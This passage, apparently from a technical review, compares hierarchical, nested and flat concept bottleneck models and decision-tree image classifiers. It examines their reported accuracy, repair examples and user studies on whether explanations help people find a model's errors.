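| Places365 | 43.68% | not tested | 47.59% | 57.91% |
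| ImageNet | 71.95% | 72.09% | 75.54% | 81.50% |

Adding concepts barely helped the flat model, so Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to the hierarchy. But another flat model, which also predicts where each concept appears in the image, reached 75.32% on ImageNet, almost the same as HIL-CBM.

Having two levels did not improve accuracy by itself. A two-level model trained without the two connections had an accuracy on specific classes of 72.03% on ImageNet and 73.90% on CUB, slightly below the flat model with the same number of concepts. Most of the gain on ImageNet came from a final stage that trains both label predictors together. This stage also retrains the remaining weights without the sparsity penalty that had been shrinking them, and that change might improve a flat model too.

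### When the two levels disagree

For 10.4% of CUB images and 15.6% of ImageNet images, HIL-CBM predicts a specific class that falls outside the broad category it predicts for the same image. Without the training that penalises these mismatches, the figures were 12.5% and 19.3%.

A contradiction is a useful warning, because at least one of the two answers must be wrong. On ImageNet, the specific answer was the more reliable guide to the broad category, even though choosing among 61 categories seems easier than choosing among 1,000 classes. The specific answer belonged to the right category 87.77% of the time, while the broad label predictor chose the right category 81.50% of the time. These figures imply that the broad answer was right in at most 30% of the contradictions, while the specific answer belonged to the right category in 40% to 70% of them. On CUB, the two were about equally reliable.

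A user can get a similar broad answer from a flat model, without a second set of concepts, by looking up which category its specific answer belongs to.

The same figures show how often knowing the right category would narrow the search. On ImageNet, 24.5% of specific answers were wrong, and half of those were still in the right broad category. On CUB, only 36% of the wrong answers were in the right category. The other errors were in the wrong category, and in a tree those have the most concepts to check.

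### A bell in a bell tower

Xie and colleagues give two examples of tracing and repairing an error. In the first, HIL-CBM identified the broad category correctly but called a bell tower a church. The concept "a bell" had led to the wrong answer, so the researchers reduced its weight for "church" and increased its weight for "bell tower". The model then gave the right answer.

The picture may well show a bell, in which case the concept score was right and the fault was in the weights. Because the broad answer was correct, the user could tell that the model had confused two similar classes. But the user could also infer this from the names "church" and "bell tower", and a user of a flat model could have made the same repair. The new weights also apply to every other picture, so the model might now classify some churches with bells as bell towers. The example doesn't include a test of this.

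In the second example, the model got both the broad category and the specific class wrong. When the researchers corrected the category and restricted the model to the classes within it, it chose the right class without any change to the weights. This is a quick way to fix an error that crosses categories, but it doesn't locate the cause, because the correct category rules out most of the wrong classes whether the original fault was a misdetected concept, a bad weight or leakage.

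Xie and colleagues also had 50 people, recruited online, rate explanations from HIL-CBM and the flat label-free model for 35 ImageNet pictures on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Flat model | HIL-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the explanation help you understand why the model chose the true class? | 2.85 | 3.39 |
| How far do you agree that the explanation is accurate? | 2.84 | 3.38 |

About half of the responses to the first question gave HIL-CBM one of the two highest ratings, compared with a third for the flat model, so people evidently preferred its explanations. But the question assumes that the model's answer was right, and nobody had to identify a wrong concept, so the ratings don't show whether people would notice an error.

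Xie and colleagues leave a quantitative evaluation of debugging to future work. They argue that a fair test is hard to design because which concept to change depends on the task and the user's knowledge. Planting a known fault would avoid part of this problem.

### Concepts in order of importance

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, take a different approach to reducing the work of checking. They arrange the concepts in nested sets. The first eight concepts form the smallest set, the first 16 form the next, and so on up to the full list. Each set has its own linear label predictor, and they train all the predictors together with one shared concept detector. A user with little time can use a small set and ignore the rest.

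The order is fixed before training. At each step, the method adds the concept with the highest value of

I(cᵢ, y) − average of I(cᵢ, cⱼ) over the concepts cⱼ already chosen.

Here I is mutual information, as in the leakage scores. The first term favours concepts that are highly informative about the label y, and the second penalises repetition. If "red breast" is already in the set, "red chest" adds little, so the method might choose beak shape instead.

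With eight concepts, the model identified 40.9% of the birds in CUB. It identified 63.2% with 16 concepts, 71.8% with 32 and 73.2% with all 112. The next table shows the results of replacing the first 16 or 32 concepts with their true values.

| Concepts corrected | Accuracy using only those concepts | Accuracy using all 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 88.71% | 83.03% |
| 32 | 98.46% | 91.92% |

Checking 32 concepts instead of 112 is much less work, although the lookup effect described earlier probably accounts for much of the accuracy. Sixteen yes-or-no values allow 65,536 combinations, more than enough to give each of 200 species its own. The researchers simulated these corrections, so the study doesn't show how many errors a person would notice.

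The order also reflects how informative the concepts are, not how likely they are to be wrong. The detector was 93.8% accurate on the first 32 concepts and 96.3% accurate on all 112, or about two wrong concepts per bird in the first 32 and about four in the whole list. A user who checks only the first 32 will therefore miss about half of the wrong concepts, which does no harm if the label predictor ignores the rest of the list. The user has fewer concepts to check because the model's answer depends on fewer, but the model doesn't show which of them is at fault.

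One version of the model, in which all the concept sets share the same weights, could help locate an error. Sharing the weights lowers accuracy on CUB only from 73.20% to 72.94%. If this version predicts "raven" with 16 concepts and "crow" with 32, the change must come from the contributions of concepts 17 to 32, so a user could start looking for the error there. Chen and colleagues don't test this use.

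### Does the checking really become logarithmic?

Chen and colleagues argue that their design can reduce the expected number of checks from K, the total number of concepts, to something proportional to log K. Their calculation assumes that a user checks the smallest set first, moves on to a larger one if the answer is still wrong, and stops when it is right. Each set is r times as large as the one before, and the probability of having to stop at a given level falls by a factor of γ from one level to the next. The expected cost then depends on r × γ:

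- If rγ is below 1, the cost stays roughly constant as K grows.
- If rγ equals 1, it grows like log K.
- If rγ is above 1, it grows like K raised to the power 1 + log_r γ.

On CUB, the researchers estimated γ at 0.9636. If each set is twice as large as the last, logarithmic growth requires a γ of 0.5. The estimated value instead gives growth of K^0.95, nearly as fast as when every concept is checked. If each "level" in the estimate is instead a single extra concept, the sets don't grow by a constant factor and the theorem doesn't apply. The fitted curve also accounts for only 48% of the variation. The measured saving on CUB is real, but these figures don't establish the logarithmic rule.

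A more practical problem is that the user has to stop when the answer becomes right, and can't tell when that is without knowing the true label.

Results on the other datasets are less encouraging. On LAD, an image dataset with 256 attributes, accuracy began to recover only after about 125 corrections. On the face dataset CelebA, accuracy became nearly perfect after three corrections, but the task was to predict the attribute "Attractive", which the published ranking lists as the first concept. If the model used that ranking, the first correction gave it the answer.

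The names in the CUB ranking may also be attached to the wrong columns. A spoon-shaped bill is sixth on the list, with 0.676 units of information about the species. A yes-or-no concept can carry that much only if it applies to between about 41% and 59% of the photographs, and spoon-shaped bills are far rarer. If the names are misplaced, a person following the list would check the wrong part of the bird.

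### What people do with a tree

The closest test of whether people can find a faulty step used image patches instead of named concepts. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied ProtoTree, a decision tree that compares a bird image with a patch from a training photograph at each branching. The full tree has 511 branchings and up to ten steps per bird, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so the researchers simplified it.

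In one study, participants saw the model's steps and selected the first one they disagreed with. They scored 52.8%, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. They understood decision trees, answering 86.5% of questions about a simple example correctly, so the difficulty was more likely in judging the individual steps. People's ratings of how similar a patch was to the bird barely correlated with the model's (0.06).

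Kim and colleagues also tested ProtoPNet, a flat model that adds up similarities to such patches. People picked the correct answer out of four 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% of the time with the tree, where guessing would give 25%. When they saw one wrong prediction at a time, they accepted 53.6% of ProtoPNet's and 62.8% of the tree's. People did better with the flat model on both tests, but the two models differed in more than structure, and people used them differently. In the four-answer task, for example, people made the tree's last two decisions themselves.

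When asked, people tend to prefer tree explanations. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) compared tree and linear explanations of image classifiers. People found the tree more satisfying and its level of detail more sufficient. But the tree was about 10% worse at reproducing the original network's answers and at classifying images.

Such preferences can be misplaced. Wan and colleagues asked people to classify heavily blurred pictures with help from a decision tree and an ordinary network, which explained its answers with a map of influential pixels. The two models always disagreed with each other, and each was right on 30% of the pictures. People agreed with the tree in 52% of responses and with the network in 28%. The tree's explanation made its answers more persuasive, although they were no more accurate.

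The same researchers found a more promising use for the path. If a model is confident at every branching except one, the image may be ambiguous at that point. They ranked ImageNet pictures by the difference between the most and least uncertain branchings. Half of the top-ranked pictures they displayed contained two objects that could each have been the label. The ordinary network's uncertainty across classes didn't identify such pictures as clearly. A path with one unusually uncertain branching could therefore help a user recognise that the problem is the reference label rather than the model.

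### When each design should help

The table combines these results with those for concept hierarchies in the previous section.

| Situation | Design that should help | Argued or measured |
|---|---|---|
| Most errors are between classes in the same small group | Class hierarchy with few concepts per branching | Argued from the number of concepts to check |
| Many errors cross between broad groups | Sparse flat model | Argued from the same counts. Measured for HIL-CBM: half of errors on ImageNet and 64% on CUB cross groups |
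| Several concepts follow by definition from one measurement | Concept hierarchy | Follows from the definitions. Measured effects of corrections on accuracy are mixed |
| Concepts describe separate details, such as a bird's wing and bill | Sparse flat model | Argued, since correcting one detail shouldn't change the others |
| A person has time to check only a fixed number of concepts | Nested sets | Measured on CUB with simulated corrections, but not with people |

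A direct comparison would have to match the two models on the number of concepts they use as well as on accuracy. If one branching of a tree uses ten concepts and a flat model uses 210 for every class, errors may be easier to locate in the tree because it is sparse rather than because it is hierarchical. Wang and Paschke matched the number of effective concepts in one experiment, but they compared only accuracy. A test of error location would also need to use the same concept detector in both models and include faults at both the top and the bottom of the tree.
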